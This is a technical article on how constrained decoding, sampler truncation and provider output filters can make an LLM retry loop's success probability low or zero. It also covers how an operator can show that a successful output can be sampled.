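Checkers often support only some of a programming language's features. TypeScript allows imports, user-defined types and forward references (uses of a function or variable before the code that defines it), but the TypeScript checker that Biagiola and colleagues tested supports none of them.

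Forward references are hard to support because the checker has to decide on each token as the model writes it. When the model calls a function that hasn't been defined, the definition may come fifty lines later or never. A checker could allow the call and backtrack if the definition never appears, but this slows generation.

A missing feature makes success impossible only when the task requires it. A program can usually avoid a forward reference by defining the function earlier or doing without it. But if the tests create an object of a class that the program must define, no program without a class can pass. A checker that doesn't support classes would then reduce p to zero, even if the model wrote a correct class every time without the constraint.

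Checkers can also forbid valid text by mistake. Park and colleagues wrote five programs for each of three simplified languages, based on Go, Java and Python, and fed them token by token to several tools, which should have permitted every token. For the Go grammar, a tool called SynCode masked valid tokens with all three vocabularies they tested. Another tool, XGrammar, couldn't load the Java grammar, and it crashed or entered an endless loop on the Go and Python grammars. These versions were from early 2025 or before, so later releases may behave differently.

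Alpay and Senturk prove that two grammars for the same language permit exactly the same tokens after any text. So if two tools enforce the same language and one forbids a token that the other permits, at least one of them is wrong.

GreatGramma, the tool that Park and colleagues built, has a known gap. In Java, the type List<List<T>> ends with two closing brackets, but GreatGramma reads ">>" as a single operator that shifts bits. Java also accepts a space between the brackets, which would let a model avoid the problem if the rest of the grammar supported such types, but the Java grammar in their tests didn't.

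### Schemas that leave out the right answer

Many constraints use JSON, a common text format for data, and JSON Schema, a language for describing which fields and values a JSON document may contain. A schema can list the permitted values of a field. If the list omits the right value, the model can't give the right answer, even if the checker works perfectly.

For example, a schema that Koo and colleagues used in their speed tests lists the classes of a game character as "Warrior", "Rogue" and "Sorceror". A program that expected the usual spelling, "Sorcerer", could never receive it. Similarly, a support-ticket schema that offers only "billing" and "delivery" has no correct value for a customer's report of a security fault. The model has to choose one of the permitted values, so every response passes the schema check but is wrong. A loop that tests only the format will accept the first response,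 while a loop that also tests the content will reject every one.

Software may also fail to support a developer's schema. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, collected 9,558 real schemas and tested six constrained-decoding systems on most of them. The best system supported twice as many schemas as the worst. The two commercial services, from OpenAI and Google, generally had the lowest coverage, but when they accepted a schema, their outputs nearly always followed it. Geng and colleagues infer that the providers support only the features they can enforce reliably. A service that rejects a schema will probably reject it on every retry, but the error message shows the developer what to fix.

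Timeouts also caused failures. Outlines, an open-source library, often took between 40 seconds and 10 minutes to process features such as lists of permitted values and array length limits. The test allowed 40 seconds to prepare the constraint and another 40 seconds to generate the output. If preparation always takes longer than the limit, every retry that starts from the beginning will also time out.

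These coverage figures don't show whether a system permits every valid document. A small model generated one greedy response per schema, and the schema counted as covered if the response followed it. A system that permitted only one valid document per schema could therefore score 100%. Geng and colleagues define "true coverage" as permitting every valid document and no others, but note that it is hard to measure because a schema can have infinitely many valid documents.

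### Tokens that span two grammar units

A grammar divides text into units such as names, brackets and numbers, but a language model's tokens don't always match these units. In the call foo(123), one token might contain the last letter of the name, the bracket and the first digit. A checker that handles only one unit at a time may forbid this token even though the text is valid.

Koo and colleagues illustrate the effect with two possible calls, each of which has two tokenizations:

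| Text | Tokens | Score | Each token within one unit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| foo(123) | fo, o(1, 2, 3) | 0.4 | No |
| bar(456) | bar, (, 456, ) | 0.3 | Yes |
| foo(123) | foo, (, 123, ) | 0.2 | Yes |
| bar(456) | ba, r(4, 5, 6) | 0.1 | No |

With all four tokenizations available, the highest-scoring one produces foo(123). If the checker forbids tokens that span two units, the highest-scoring tokenization left produces bar(456). A decoder that always returns the highest-scoring sequence would then never return foo(123), though a random sampler still could.

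In 2024, Koo and colleagues found this restriction in the grammar component of Outlines, which they described as using a precomputed index. In 2025, Park and colleagues reported that the component instead checked each token while the model was running. The 2024 finding may therefore not apply to newer versions, and an operator who depends on the component should test the installed version.

*Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2024) measured how much spanning tokens matter by having two models answer grade-school mathematics questions in JSON and varying how many units a token could span. The table shows the share of correct answers.

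| Constraint | Mistral 7B | Llama-2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 15.5% |
| No spanning tokens | 30.8% | 0.0% |
| Some spanning tokens | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| All valid tokens | 41.8% | 15.7% |

Without certain spanning tokens, Llama-2 couldn't in practice write a list with more than one object, and its answers suffered. Longer lists were still possible in principle, because the closing bracket and the comma between two objects also exist as separate tokens. But the model had learned to write them with a combined token and gave the separate ones very little probability, so retrying would probably have been hopeless.

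A partial fix can lower accuracy. Mistral's fell from 30.8% to 10.0% when the checker permitted only some of the spanning tokens, and only the checker that permitted all of them matched unconstrained decoding. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call such a checker "minimally invasive", meaning that the constrained model can still generate every valid output that the unconstrained model can.

### Dead ends

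Sometimes the checker permits no token at all. Every logit is then minus infinity, so softmax would divide zero by zero. The software must stop, backtrack or ignore the constraint.

An exact checker avoids dead ends by permitting a token only if a valid completion can follow it. Simpler checkers detect an error only after the model has made it. Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) note in *Approximately Aligned Decoding* that constrained generation normally assumes at least one permitted token always exists, and needs backtracking when none does.

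One of their tests used a simulated model that wrote three letters, choosing A, B or C with equal probability each time. Only AAA and BAA were valid. Suppose a checker examines only complete three-letter strings and can't backtrack. It permits all nine two-letter openings, but only AA and BA can lead to a valid string. Those two always succeed and the other seven reach a dead end, so the success probability is 2/9, or about 22%, compared with 2/27, or about 7%, without the constraint. A checker that looked ahead would raise the probability to 100%.

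A dead end is therefore an ordinary failed attempt if other routes remain open. Dead ends make p zero only if every route leads to one. A schema that asks for five different values from a list of three would have this effect, because the model could write three values but never a valid fourth.

Diffusion language models, which fill in tokens in no fixed order, can have a milder version of this problem. *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) describes cases where the model keeps proposing tokens that the checker rejects, so generation nearly stalls. Its remedy is to insert a partial text that has already passed the check and continue from there.

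### Truncation before or after masking

Truncation can create a dead end even when the checker is sound and complete. The six tokens in the earlier example have probabilities of 0.50, 0.22, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.03. If the grammar permits only D and E at this step, top-k = 3 leaves no permitted token, because it keeps only A, B and C.

| Order | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
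| Top-k = 3, then masking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Masking, then top-k = 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.615 | 0.385 | 0 |

If the software truncates first, no tokens remain after masking. If it masks first, D and E are the only candidates, and top-k keeps both. A stricter rule could still remove one of them. For example, top-p = 0.6 after masking would keep only D.

The wrong order can also cause failures without a visible error. If the grammar permits C and D, truncating first leaves only C, so the model continues normally and the response follows the grammar. A retry loop that needs D will never succeed, and the output gives no sign that the grammar permitted D.

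Koo and colleagues describe a procedure that masks the logits before sampling. They contrast it with PICARD, an older system that takes the k most likely tokens and checks whether they are valid. They warn that methods like PICARD may have trouble when the constraint requires an unlikely token.

Masking before truncation can also let a retry loop succeed when it otherwise couldn't. Without a grammar, top-k = 3 makes D impossible, but applying the grammar first removes the tokens ranked above D and makes it the most likely token, with a probability of 0.615.

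### Constrained TypeScript generation in practice

In June 2026, Biagiola and colleagues published a comparison of constrained and unconstrained code generation. They used TypeScript versions of two benchmarks of short programming tasks with tests, HumanEval (159 tasks) and MBPP (390 tasks). Six open models attempted every HumanEval task ten times at each of three temperatures. The weakest and strongest models also attempted MBPP. Each attempt was limited to 1,000 tokens and 300 seconds.

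The table gives the share of HumanEval solutions that passed all their tests at a temperature of 0.1.

| Model | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 35.7% | 32.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.4% | 50.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 70.4% | 67.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 82.3% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8% | 68.0% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 50.3% | 46.5% |

Unconstrained decoding scored higher for every model, on MBPP as well. At a temperature of 1.0, the differences for Gemma-2-2B and CodeLlama on HumanEval were not statistically significant. For Qwen-2.5-32B, 3.5% of the constrained attempts in the table reached a limit, compared with none of the unconstrained ones. Timeouts therefore explain at most about a third of its ten-point loss.

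One HumanEval task asks how many even and odd palindromic numbers there are up to n. In one unconstrained solution, Gemma-2-2B called a function, isPalindrome, and defined it further down. TypeScript accepts this forward reference, but the checker that enforces the constraint doesn't. Under the constraint, the model had already written "is" when the checker rejected the rest of the name, so it completed the name as isNaN, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. The program compiled but gave the wrong answer. In other cases, the same substitution led the model to repeat itself until it reached a limit.

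The probability of success on this task may not be zero, because a program could compare the digits inside the loop, without a helper function and so without a forward reference. The lower scores are benchmark averages, so they don't establish that any particular task became impossible.

The study contains some evidence that tasks remained possible under the constraint. For 40 of the 159 HumanEval tasks, none of Qwen-2.5-32B's ten solutions passed the checker. If the constraint had made all 40 impossible, no model could have scored above 74.8% with it. But after Biagiola and colleagues trained the model to write code that the same checker accepts, its constrained score rose from 72.3% to 77.6%. At least five of the 40 tasks must therefore have had a permitted solution, which the training made the model more likely to write.

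The benchmarks also exclude the clearest cases of impossibility. Both consist of standalone functions, and Biagiola and colleagues explain that existing checkers can't handle ones based on whole software projects because the checkers don't support features such as user-defined classes. An operator who used this checker on a large codebase could therefore encounter far more impossible tasks than these scores suggest.

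### What happens when the checker is complete

Biagiola and colleagues then tested TOML, a simple format for configuration files, for which they could write a complete syntax checker. They also made four incomplete versions of the checker, which forbade either comments, dotted keys (a short way to write nested fields), all optional spaces, or only the space before an equals sign. Three models each attempted 100 tasks ten times. The table shows how often the output matched the reference answer exactly.

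| Checker | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-32B | Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| Complete | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No comments | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No dotted keys | 48.8% | 41.3% | 63.0% |
| No optional spaces | 33.9% | 29.2% | 15.7% |
| No space before "=" | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

The complete checker raised Gemma's score by 54% relative to unconstrained decoding. It made a small difference for Qwen-2.5-32B and had no effect on the largest model, which already made almost no syntax errors. Forbidding one optional space reduced the largest model's score from 62.5% to 1.9%, and nearly all of its attempts under that constraint ran out of time or tokens.

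Since the space has no meaning in TOML, every document that this checker forbids has an equivalent that it permits. The model still succeeded in about 19 of 1,000 attempts. At that rate on every task, a retry loop would need about 53 attempts on average, although the real rate probably varied widely between tasks. More attempts or a longer time limit might help.

If the checker permits every response that the loop would accept, masking can't make any of them less likely, because it rescales probabilities in the same way as truncation. Without truncation or a length limit, a complete constraint can therefore raise p but can't lower it.

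Constrained decoding can greatly increase the share of valid outputs. Melcer and colleagues consider a model with the same chance of error at every token. If that chance is 2%, only about one in 430 attempts at a 300-token output is free of errors. A complete and sound checker that prevents these errors would make every finished output valid. In a test by Koo and colleagues, constrained decoding raised the share of responses in the required format from 9% to 100% for Gemma-2B and from 65% to 100% for Gemma-7B. A correctly formatted answer can still have the wrong content, so p may rise by much less than these figures.

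### How masking changes relative probabilities

Masking can make a valid but unlikely answer much more common than it should be. *GrammarRL* (2026) explains that a mask indicates whether the text so far can lead to a valid output, but not how likely the model is to produce one. The sampler can therefore choose an opening whose likely continuations are all invalid, and the mask then forces it into an unlikely valid one.

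Alpay and Senturk give an example in which the only valid outputs are "a" and "ba". The model starts with "a" with probability 0.6 and then stops with probability 0.1, so it produces "a" with probability 0.06. It starts with "b" with probability 0.4, follows it with "a" with probability 0.01, and then always stops, so it produces "ba" with probability 0.004. The table compares masking with a loop that discards invalid outputs and tries again.

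| Method | Returns "a" | Returns "ba" | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry until the output is valid | 93.75% | 6.25% | 15.6 |
| Masking | 60% | 40% | 1 |

Masking makes both answers more likely in a single attempt, so it helps a loop that needs either of them. But if the loop tests only whether the output is valid and the right answer is "a", masking saves nearly 15 attempts on average while raising the chance that the loop stops with a wrong answer from about 6% to 40%.

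Longer outputs can magnify the distortion. In *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a grammar permits 17 strings of five binary digits that the model considers equally likely. Only one begins with 0. Masking gives that string a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/17, because the sampler chooses the first digit regardless of how many valid strings begin with it.

An unlikely continuation may also be poor. Melcer and colleagues asked Mistral-7B-Instruct for a history of artificial intelligence without the letter "A" and masked every token that contained it. The output included phrases such as "computionl modeles" and Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones. It satisfied the letter ban, but a check for readable English would have rejected it.

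Backtracking can reduce the distortion. In an example from *AdapTrack* (2025), a model writing code generated the token "matrix" and then gave the forbidden token "rank" a probability of 99.59%. Ordinary masking would keep "matrix" and force a different continuation. AdapTrack instead backtracks because the forbidden token is so probable, and usually replaces "matrix". The output then matches the model's own probabilities more closely, but backtracking can't recover an answer that the constraint forbids.

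## Output filters that discard successful responses

An output filter checks what a model has written and either passes it on or discards it. A grammar mask removes tokens before the model can pick them, but an output filter can discard a correct, finished answer. The retry loop's check runs only on what the filter lets through.

Write a(y) for the probability that the filter passes the response y. The success probability of an attempt is then

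p = Σ q(y) × a(y), summed over all y in S,

where S is the success set and q(y) is the probability that the sampler produces y. Suppose the model can produce two successful responses, A with probability 0.15 and B with probability 0.05.

| Responses the filter blocks | Success probability | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 | 5 |
| A | 0.05 | 20 |
| B | 0.15 | 6.7 |
| A and B | 0 | Never succeeds |

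If the filter blocks both, the loop can never succeed, even though the model writes a correct answer in one attempt out of five. An engineer who tested the same model without the filter would expect the loop to finish in about five attempts.

Unlike truncation, a filter that only discards text doesn't make the other responses more likely. When it blocks A, each attempt has a 0.15 probability of producing A and failing.

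### Errors, interrupted responses and internal retries

Some filters replace the response with an error or an empty message, and others interrupt the model while it is writing. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, describes classifiers of the second kind, which monitor the text as it arrives. A developer's program may receive the start of a response and then a notice that the classifier has stopped it.

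Interrupting a response rules out every possible continuation. If an opening with a probability of 0.4 always triggers the classifier at the 50th token, the loop loses every response that begins that way, even those that would pass a filter reading the whole text. Keeping the fragment is also risky, because a check that only looks for a number might accept it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard partial output.

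A model can also refuse without any filter acting, and the program receives the refusal as ordinary text. If sampling is random, a retry may produce an answer.

A filtering service can also resample internally until a response passes. In the example above, if the filter blocks only A, resampling raises the success probability of each call from 0.05 to 0.05 / 0.85, or about 0.059. If it blocks both A and B, the probability is 0 / 0.80, which is still zero. Every call then returns a normal-looking wrong answer, so the loop's log contains no sign of a filter. If the filter blocks everything and the service doesn't limit resampling, the call never returns.

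Anthropic offers a more visible version of an internal retry, in which a different model makes the second attempt. A developer can ask for the default fallback or name up to three models. When a safety classifier declines the request, the service runs it on the next model and reports which one answered. If b is the probability that the classifier declines the original model's attempt, the success probability becomes

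p = p₁ + b × p₂,

where p₁ is the probability that the original model produces a successful response that passes, and p₂ is the same probability for the fallback model after a refusal. With p₁ = 0, b = 1 and p₂ = 0.3, a loop that could never succeed becomes one that needs about three calls on average.

The fallback can fail too. If every model in the list declines, the program receives the last refusal. If the fallback model is overloaded, the service skips it and returns the earlier refusal, though a later call might succeed. For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic's service usually sends requests in the same conversation straight to the model that answered, because the original model would predictably decline again.

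### Banned tokens and phrases

Software can also enforce a ban while the model is writing. It bans a single token by masking it at every step. It bans a three-token phrase by masking the third token whenever the model has just written the first two. The model then writes something else, so the attempt isn't wasted.

Most words have several tokenizations, so banning one token doesn't necessarily ban the word. Banning a string blocks all of them, but it may also block text the operator didn't mean to ban. Suppose a company bans the string "kill" from its customer-service messages and then reuses the settings for a coding assistant. The assistant can no longer write "skill" or the Unix command `kill`, which ends a running process. If a check requires a script that uses that command, p is zero.

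Some software may penalize a token heavily instead of banning it. Subtracting 100 from the token's logit multiplies its odds relative to the other tokens by about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The token is still possible in exact arithmetic, but no realistic number of retries would produce it, and almost any truncation rule would remove it.

Google's *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)* lists the reasons a model's response can end. One of them, BLOCKLIST, means that generation stopped because the content contained forbidden terms. The model can therefore write a forbidden term, but the response ends there. The retry loop can read this finish reason, whereas a silent ban during generation leaves no such record.

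### Filters against copying

Several providers filter text that reproduces existing material. Google's list includes RECITATION, for possible copyright violations, and a 2024 version of its Gemini API reference uses the code for content "flagged for recitation reasons". Anthropic explains in *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?* that this error on Claude generally comes from efforts to stop the model from reproducing existing works, not from a judgement about whether the content is proper. It acknowledges that the blocks also affect users who did not intend to copy anything.

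Filters that discard successful responses matter most when the model has memorised the required text. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, Pythia 12B completed a passage in 16.2% of attempts. If a filter blocked that passage, the model would still generate it just as often, but the retry loop would never succeed.

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, can discard suggestions that match public code. When GitHub introduced the option in June 2022, it applied to matches of at least 150 characters, ignoring whitespace, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022). Copilot's current documentation says the tool compares the suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters in all, with an index of public repositories on GitHub. GitHub says less than 1% of suggestions match.

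That average is a poor guide for a loop whose task has only one correct text. For example, CRC-32, a common error-detection method, uses a standard table of 256 constants. If a check requires this table in its usual form, nearly every correct answer will match public code. A check that tests only the program's behaviour would accept many other programs, so the same filter might have little effect.

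The effect also depends on the product. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) explains that the company's autonomous agent doesn't support blocking, so even when an organisation sets its policy to "Block", the agent keeps the matching code and highlights it in the session log. A task that is impossible with inline suggestions could therefore be possible with the agent under the same policy.

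### Fixed rules and variable verdicts

A filter with fixed rules always returns the same result for the same text, so a(y) is either zero or one. If the filter blocks the only acceptable response, every retry that produces it will fail. Copilot's filter works this way between updates to its index, which GitHub refreshes every few months.

A classifier estimates whether a text belongs to a forbidden category. Its result for a given text may also be the same every time, but it can vary if the classifier considers the rest of the conversation, if its provider updates it, or if rounding moves a borderline score across the threshold. In these cases, a(y) can lie between zero and one. If a classifier passes response A one time in ten and always blocks B, p is 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.015, and the loop needs about 67 attempts on average.

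An output filter may have blocked a harmless word list requested by a user of Cursor, a code editor that uses models from several providers. A reply in the support forum thread *Getting request violated model provider acceptance policy* called the block a false positive by Anthropic's filter and said that such blocks are "often transient" and that a second try often works. The second try may work because the model writes a different list, so this doesn't show that the classifier gives different results for the same text.

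Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that sending a refused request to the same model again usually brings another refusal. Even when the classifier's verdict varies, a loop that resubmits forbidden content until the classifier makes a mistake defeats the filter's purpose. Retrying makes sense only when the verdict can vary and the block was probably an error, and then only once or twice.

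### Loops that kept requesting a licence

The clearest reports of this problem involve standard software licences. A project that adopts the GNU General Public License (GPL), or its variant the AGPL, normally includes the full licence text in a file. That text is several thousand words long and must be exact, so essentially only one output can succeed. Many public projects contain the same file, so a filter against copying is likely to flag it.

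*Claude Code fails to fetch or create the GPL v3.0 license*, a forum post by the user mccoyb from September 2025, describes two failures in a row. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, first tried to download the licence and received error 429 (too many requests). It then tried to write the file itself, and the output filter blocked it. A loop that counted both only as failures would treat them alike, although waiting and trying again is a sensible response to a 429 error and is unlikely to help with the block.

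*When AI Agents Hit a Wall*, an article by a blogger named Oleg, reproduces the log of a retry loop. A developer asked GitHub's Copilot agent to apply the AGPL to several projects. According to the log, the software "retried 5 times", and the last error was "Output blocked by content filtering policy". The start of the message described this as an internal error, but the error code suggested an invalid request. Other users advised the developer to clear caches and sign in again, which couldn't have helped. After the developer added the licence file by hand, the agent completed later changes.

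In *Tell HN*, a forum post from May 2026, the user freedomben reports the same error from Claude on three projects and four attempts. *How to turn this off?*, a complaint on Cursor's forum, had a licence file attached. The reply attributed the block to Claude's safety filters and said Cursor couldn't turn them off. The user objected that the block had nothing to do with safety, and Anthropic's account of the error supports that.

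None of these reports proves that p was zero, because each describes only a few failures. The Copilot agent also handled a fourth project without trouble, and Oleg doesn't explain why. Still, the same kind of text failed for several users over several months, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

Claude Code now limits these retries. It makes up to ten for temporary faults such as an overloaded server. If the output filter stops a response before the model has finished thinking or begun its text, Claude Code retries the request once before showing the error. It does not retry a request denied by an organisation's own policy check, because Anthropic says the denial concerns the content. Earlier versions could send such a request again, even to a different model.

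### Recording a filter stop

A retry loop can respond properly only if its log distinguishes a filter stop from a wrong answer, a length limit and a network fault. Providers usually supply a code for this. In the table, Inspect is the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) program for evaluating models, and the Claude stop reasons come from Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*.

| Signal | What it means |
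|---|---|
| Claude: "refusal" | A safety classifier declined the request or stopped the response |
| Claude: error 400, "Output blocked by content filtering policy" | A filter blocked the output, usually for reproducing existing text |
| Google: SAFETY or PROHIBITED_CONTENT | The response may have contained unsafe or prohibited content |
| Google: RECITATION | The response may have violated copyright |
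| Google: BLOCKLIST | The response contained a forbidden term |
| Inspect: "content_filter" | A classifier declined, and so did any fallback models |
| Claude: "max_tokens"; Google: MAX_TOKENS | The response reached its length limit |

These codes are easy to miss. A Claude refusal arrives with status 200, the HTTP code for success, so a monitor that counts only errors will overlook it. In batch jobs, Anthropic's service marks a refused request as "succeeded". A loop that treats that as completion would stop without an answer, while one that ignores the code and checks only the text would reject the empty response and try again.

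Some error messages suggest trying again when a retry won't help. Warp, whose platform runs coding agents, documents an error for tasks that its content classifier blocks. According to the documentation, the error isn't retryable and the task has failed, but the message in the example response begins "Unable to start cloud agent. Please try again". Warp keeps the wording vague for security reasons, so a program should rely on the error type rather than the message.

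After a filter stop, a loop should make at most a single retry or use a fallback that the provider supports, and otherwise end or refer the task to a person. Further retries can be expensive. Anthropic charges for the text a model wrote before a classifier interrupted it, and in some categories it charges even for refusals that come before any output. All refusals count towards the customer's rate limits. Anthropic also warns that it may suspend accounts that repeatedly try to obtain copyrighted content, and an unattended loop could look like such an attempt.

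A refusal can also affect later attempts, because many agents keep the whole conversation and add each new request to the end. Anthropic warns that refusals will continue if the request that triggered the classifier stays in the conversation. One blocked step could therefore reduce p to zero for later steps that the classifier would otherwise have allowed.

### Tasks that require forbidden output

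If every answer that passes the check contains something the filter always blocks, the specification is inconsistent, and no sampler setting can produce an answer that passes both.

Developers can create this conflict without noticing. Many programs ask a model to explain its working in a JSON field called "reasoning", which the schema may require. Some Claude models have a classifier that declines requests to reproduce their internal reasoning in the response, and *Refusals and fallback* lists such a field as a common cause of these refusals. If the classifier declines every such request, the loop can't succeed while the schema requires the field. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for these refusals and tells developers to change the prompt instead of retrying. Its guide suggests asking for a short explanation of the answer, which would usually mean changing the schema too.

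Other conflicts arise from the subject of the task. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, cites police analysts who review threats, health workers who process notes from crisis interventions, and moderators who study user reports. A summary of a threat may have to repeat the threat, and a filter can't easily tell that from making one.

AWS recommends first checking whether the provider's policy permits the intended use. If the policy forbids it, the operator has to change or abandon the task. If the policy permits it, the block is probably a false positive, which the operator can report to the provider with the request ID. A retry loop can't distinguish these cases because it would receive the same refusal in both.

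## How to show that a successful output can be sampled

The success probability p is a sum of nonnegative terms, so it is positive if any term is positive. To prove that a retry loop can succeed, an operator therefore needs only one response, called a witness, that the sampler can produce, that passes any filter, and that the check accepts. Proving that p is zero is usually much harder because it requires ruling out every response in the success set.

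The easiest way to show that a successful output can be sampled is to find a past success. If the loop has accepted a response before, and the prompt, model, sampling settings, grammar, length limit and filter are all unchanged, then p is positive, because a sampler never picks a token with probability zero. A success on a test server may not be possible on the deployed one if their default settings differ. Someone should also read the response, since a faulty check may have accepted a wrong answer.

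A witness applies to one prompt, so a loop that rewrites its prompt after each failure needs a broader guarantee.

### What a run of failures can show

If the loop has never succeeded, its failures still give an upper bound on p. The probability that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were larger than this, a run of n failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

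| Failures in a row | Upper bound on p, 95% confidence | Average attempts per success at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 4 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 34 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 334 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 334,000 |

The upper bound on the success rate never reaches zero, but it can be low enough to justify giving up. If each attempt has at most a 0.3% chance of success, another ten attempts have at most a 3% chance of producing a success.

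A single success proves that p, the probability that an attempt succeeds, is positive, but it gives only a rough estimate of p. With one success in 1,000 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 0.0025% to 0.56%, so the average wait for the next success could be between about 180 and 40,000 attempts.

Measuring a small p by sampling takes many samples. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) calculate that a reliable estimate of a probability of 0.001 would need about 100,000. Their paper, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, studies how likely models are to reproduce passages from their training data.

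### Testing a known answer

Sometimes an operator already has an answer that the check accepts, such as a reference solution. Teacher-forced scoring can then show whether the sampler could produce it, without any sampling. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Build the exact input that the deployed loop sends, including any hidden instructions and formatting.
2. Split the answer into tokens and add the end token.
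3. Run the model once on the input and answer together, and record the logits at each position in the answer.
4. At each position, apply the deployed sampler's steps in their deployed order. These may include temperature, truncation, grammar masks, banned tokens and penalties for repetition.
5. Confirm that the kept set contains the token the answer needs, and note its rescaled probability. The end token needs the same test.
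6. Multiply the rescaled probabilities.
7. Confirm that the answer fits the length limit, passes the filter, and satisfies the check in the form in which the loop would receive it.

If the answer passes every step and the filter always accepts it, p is at least the product from step 6. The loop's average number of attempts is then at most 1 divided by that product.

Suppose a check requires the text "total_count", which the tokenizer splits into "total" and "_count". The deployed sampler uses temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. Top-p keeps a token if the probabilities of the tokens ranked above it add up to less than 0.9.

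| Token needed | Model's probability | Total ranked above it | Total of the kept set | Rescaled probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "total" | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.326 |
| "_count" | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.269 |
| End token | 0.06 | 0.8995 | 0.9595 | 0.063 |

All three tokens are in their kept sets, and the product of their probabilities is about 0.0055. If the answer also passes step 7, the loop needs at most about 182 attempts on average.

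Software that does this calculation should add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. The smallest positive number in single precision is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the product for a long answer can round to zero even when every token is available.

If the kept set lacks a token that the answer needs, the test has ruled out only one token sequence. Another tokenization of the same text or another acceptable answer might still be possible. In the example, suppose top-p had removed the end token but kept a line break, and the check ignores blank lines. The operator could then test "total_count" followed by a line break and the end token.

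Reasoning models need an extra step because the complete response includes the reasoning before the answer. An operator may know the right answer without having any reasoning that the model could have written. The operator can have the deployed sampler generate some reasoning and then score the known answer as its continuation. The reasoning has positive probability because the sampler produced it. If every token of the answer is also available, the reasoning and answer together are a witness.

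Wadhwa and colleagues used a similar division to test whether models' answers followed from their reasoning. They sampled 50 pieces of reasoning for each prompt and analysed the possible answers after each one. For a retry loop, averaging the known answer's probability over many samples of reasoning would estimate how often the model gives that answer.

### Tokens close to the cutoff

Top-p only narrowly keeps the end token in the example. The probabilities of the tokens ranked above it add up to 0.8995. If rounding raised that total to 0.9001, top-p would exclude the end token, and the sampler would assign this witness a probability of zero.

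Such a change is plausible because the scoring run and the deployed server may add numbers in a different order, which also makes greedy decoding vary at temperature zero. The loop might then succeed only on some servers or at some times of day.

As a precaution, the operator can repeat the test with slightly stricter settings. At top-p = 0.88, "total" and "_count" would still pass comfortably, but the end token would fail. The operator would then know to look for a safer witness or loosen the deployed setting. For top-k, the operator can check the gap between the logits of the needed token and the most likely excluded token. If the needed token is several times as probable as the excluded one, small numerical changes are unlikely to push it out of the top k.

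Likewise, if a token narrowly misses the cutoff in one scoring run, the deployed sampler may still sometimes keep it.

### Searching for a witness with beam search

When no answer is known, the operator has to search for one. Ordinary beam search ranks responses by the model's original probabilities, so it may return a response that the deployed sampler can't produce. Cooper and colleagues developed a version for top-k sampling that considers only the tokens top-k keeps. Their main experiments used a beam width of 20 and k = 40, so each step produces up to 800 candidates, ranked by their rescaled probabilities. At the last step, the search returns all the candidates and their exact probabilities under top-k sampling, instead of only the best 20.

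Adding up the probabilities of the successful results gives a lower bound on p. Apart from rounding error, the bound is certain because the search calculates each probability instead of estimating it from samples.

The search takes about as much compute as generating 20 samples. In one test, Llama 2 7B had roughly a 1% chance of continuing a passage from *The Great Gatsby* almost word for word. The search's lower bound on that chance was 89% of the value Cooper and colleagues had estimated from 10,000 samples. None of 20 ordinary samples succeeded.

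Beam search works well here because a response with a reasonable probability must stay close to the model's top choices. A token that isn't ranked first has a probability of at most one half, so ten such tokens bring the probability of the whole response below 0.001. A response with a probability of at least 0.001 can therefore contain at most nine of them, however long it is, and at most two tokens from outside the top ten.

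In many tasks, the probability of success is spread across many unlikely outputs. For example, thousands of correct programs might each have a probability of one in a million and together give a useful p, even though the 20 most probable openings all lead to the same mistake. A search that finds no success leaves the lower bound at zero, which doesn't show whether p is positive.

Cooper and colleagues counted a response as a success if it was within five token edits of a 50-token target. A retry loop would use its own check instead. The published algorithm also discards any response that ends before the full 50 tokens, so a version for retry loops would have to set these finished responses aside and check them.

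Their results show how much the strictness of a check can matter. For 1,289 passages from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 2 70B with top-k = 40 could not produce the target's exact token sequence, yet the target's close variants had a total probability of at least 0.001, and in some cases over 0.85. Many of the differences were trivial. One variant, with a probability of 0.777, differed from its target only in the spacing after a dash.

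A retry loop that compared the output with the stored text character by character might never succeed on such a passage. If the check ignored spacing, the loop could succeed on the first or second attempt.

### Lower and upper bounds with BEAVER

BEAVER, the method from Wadhwa and colleagues, gives an upper bound on p as well as a lower one. It builds a tree in which each branch is a token and each node is the text written so far. It starts with an empty response and bounds of 0 and 1, then repeatedly selects the most probable unprocessed node. If the node is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens. If the node is a complete response, the check accepts or rejects it.

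The lower bound is the total probability of the accepted responses. The upper bound is one minus the total probability of the rejected ones, since every unexplored branch might still lead to success.

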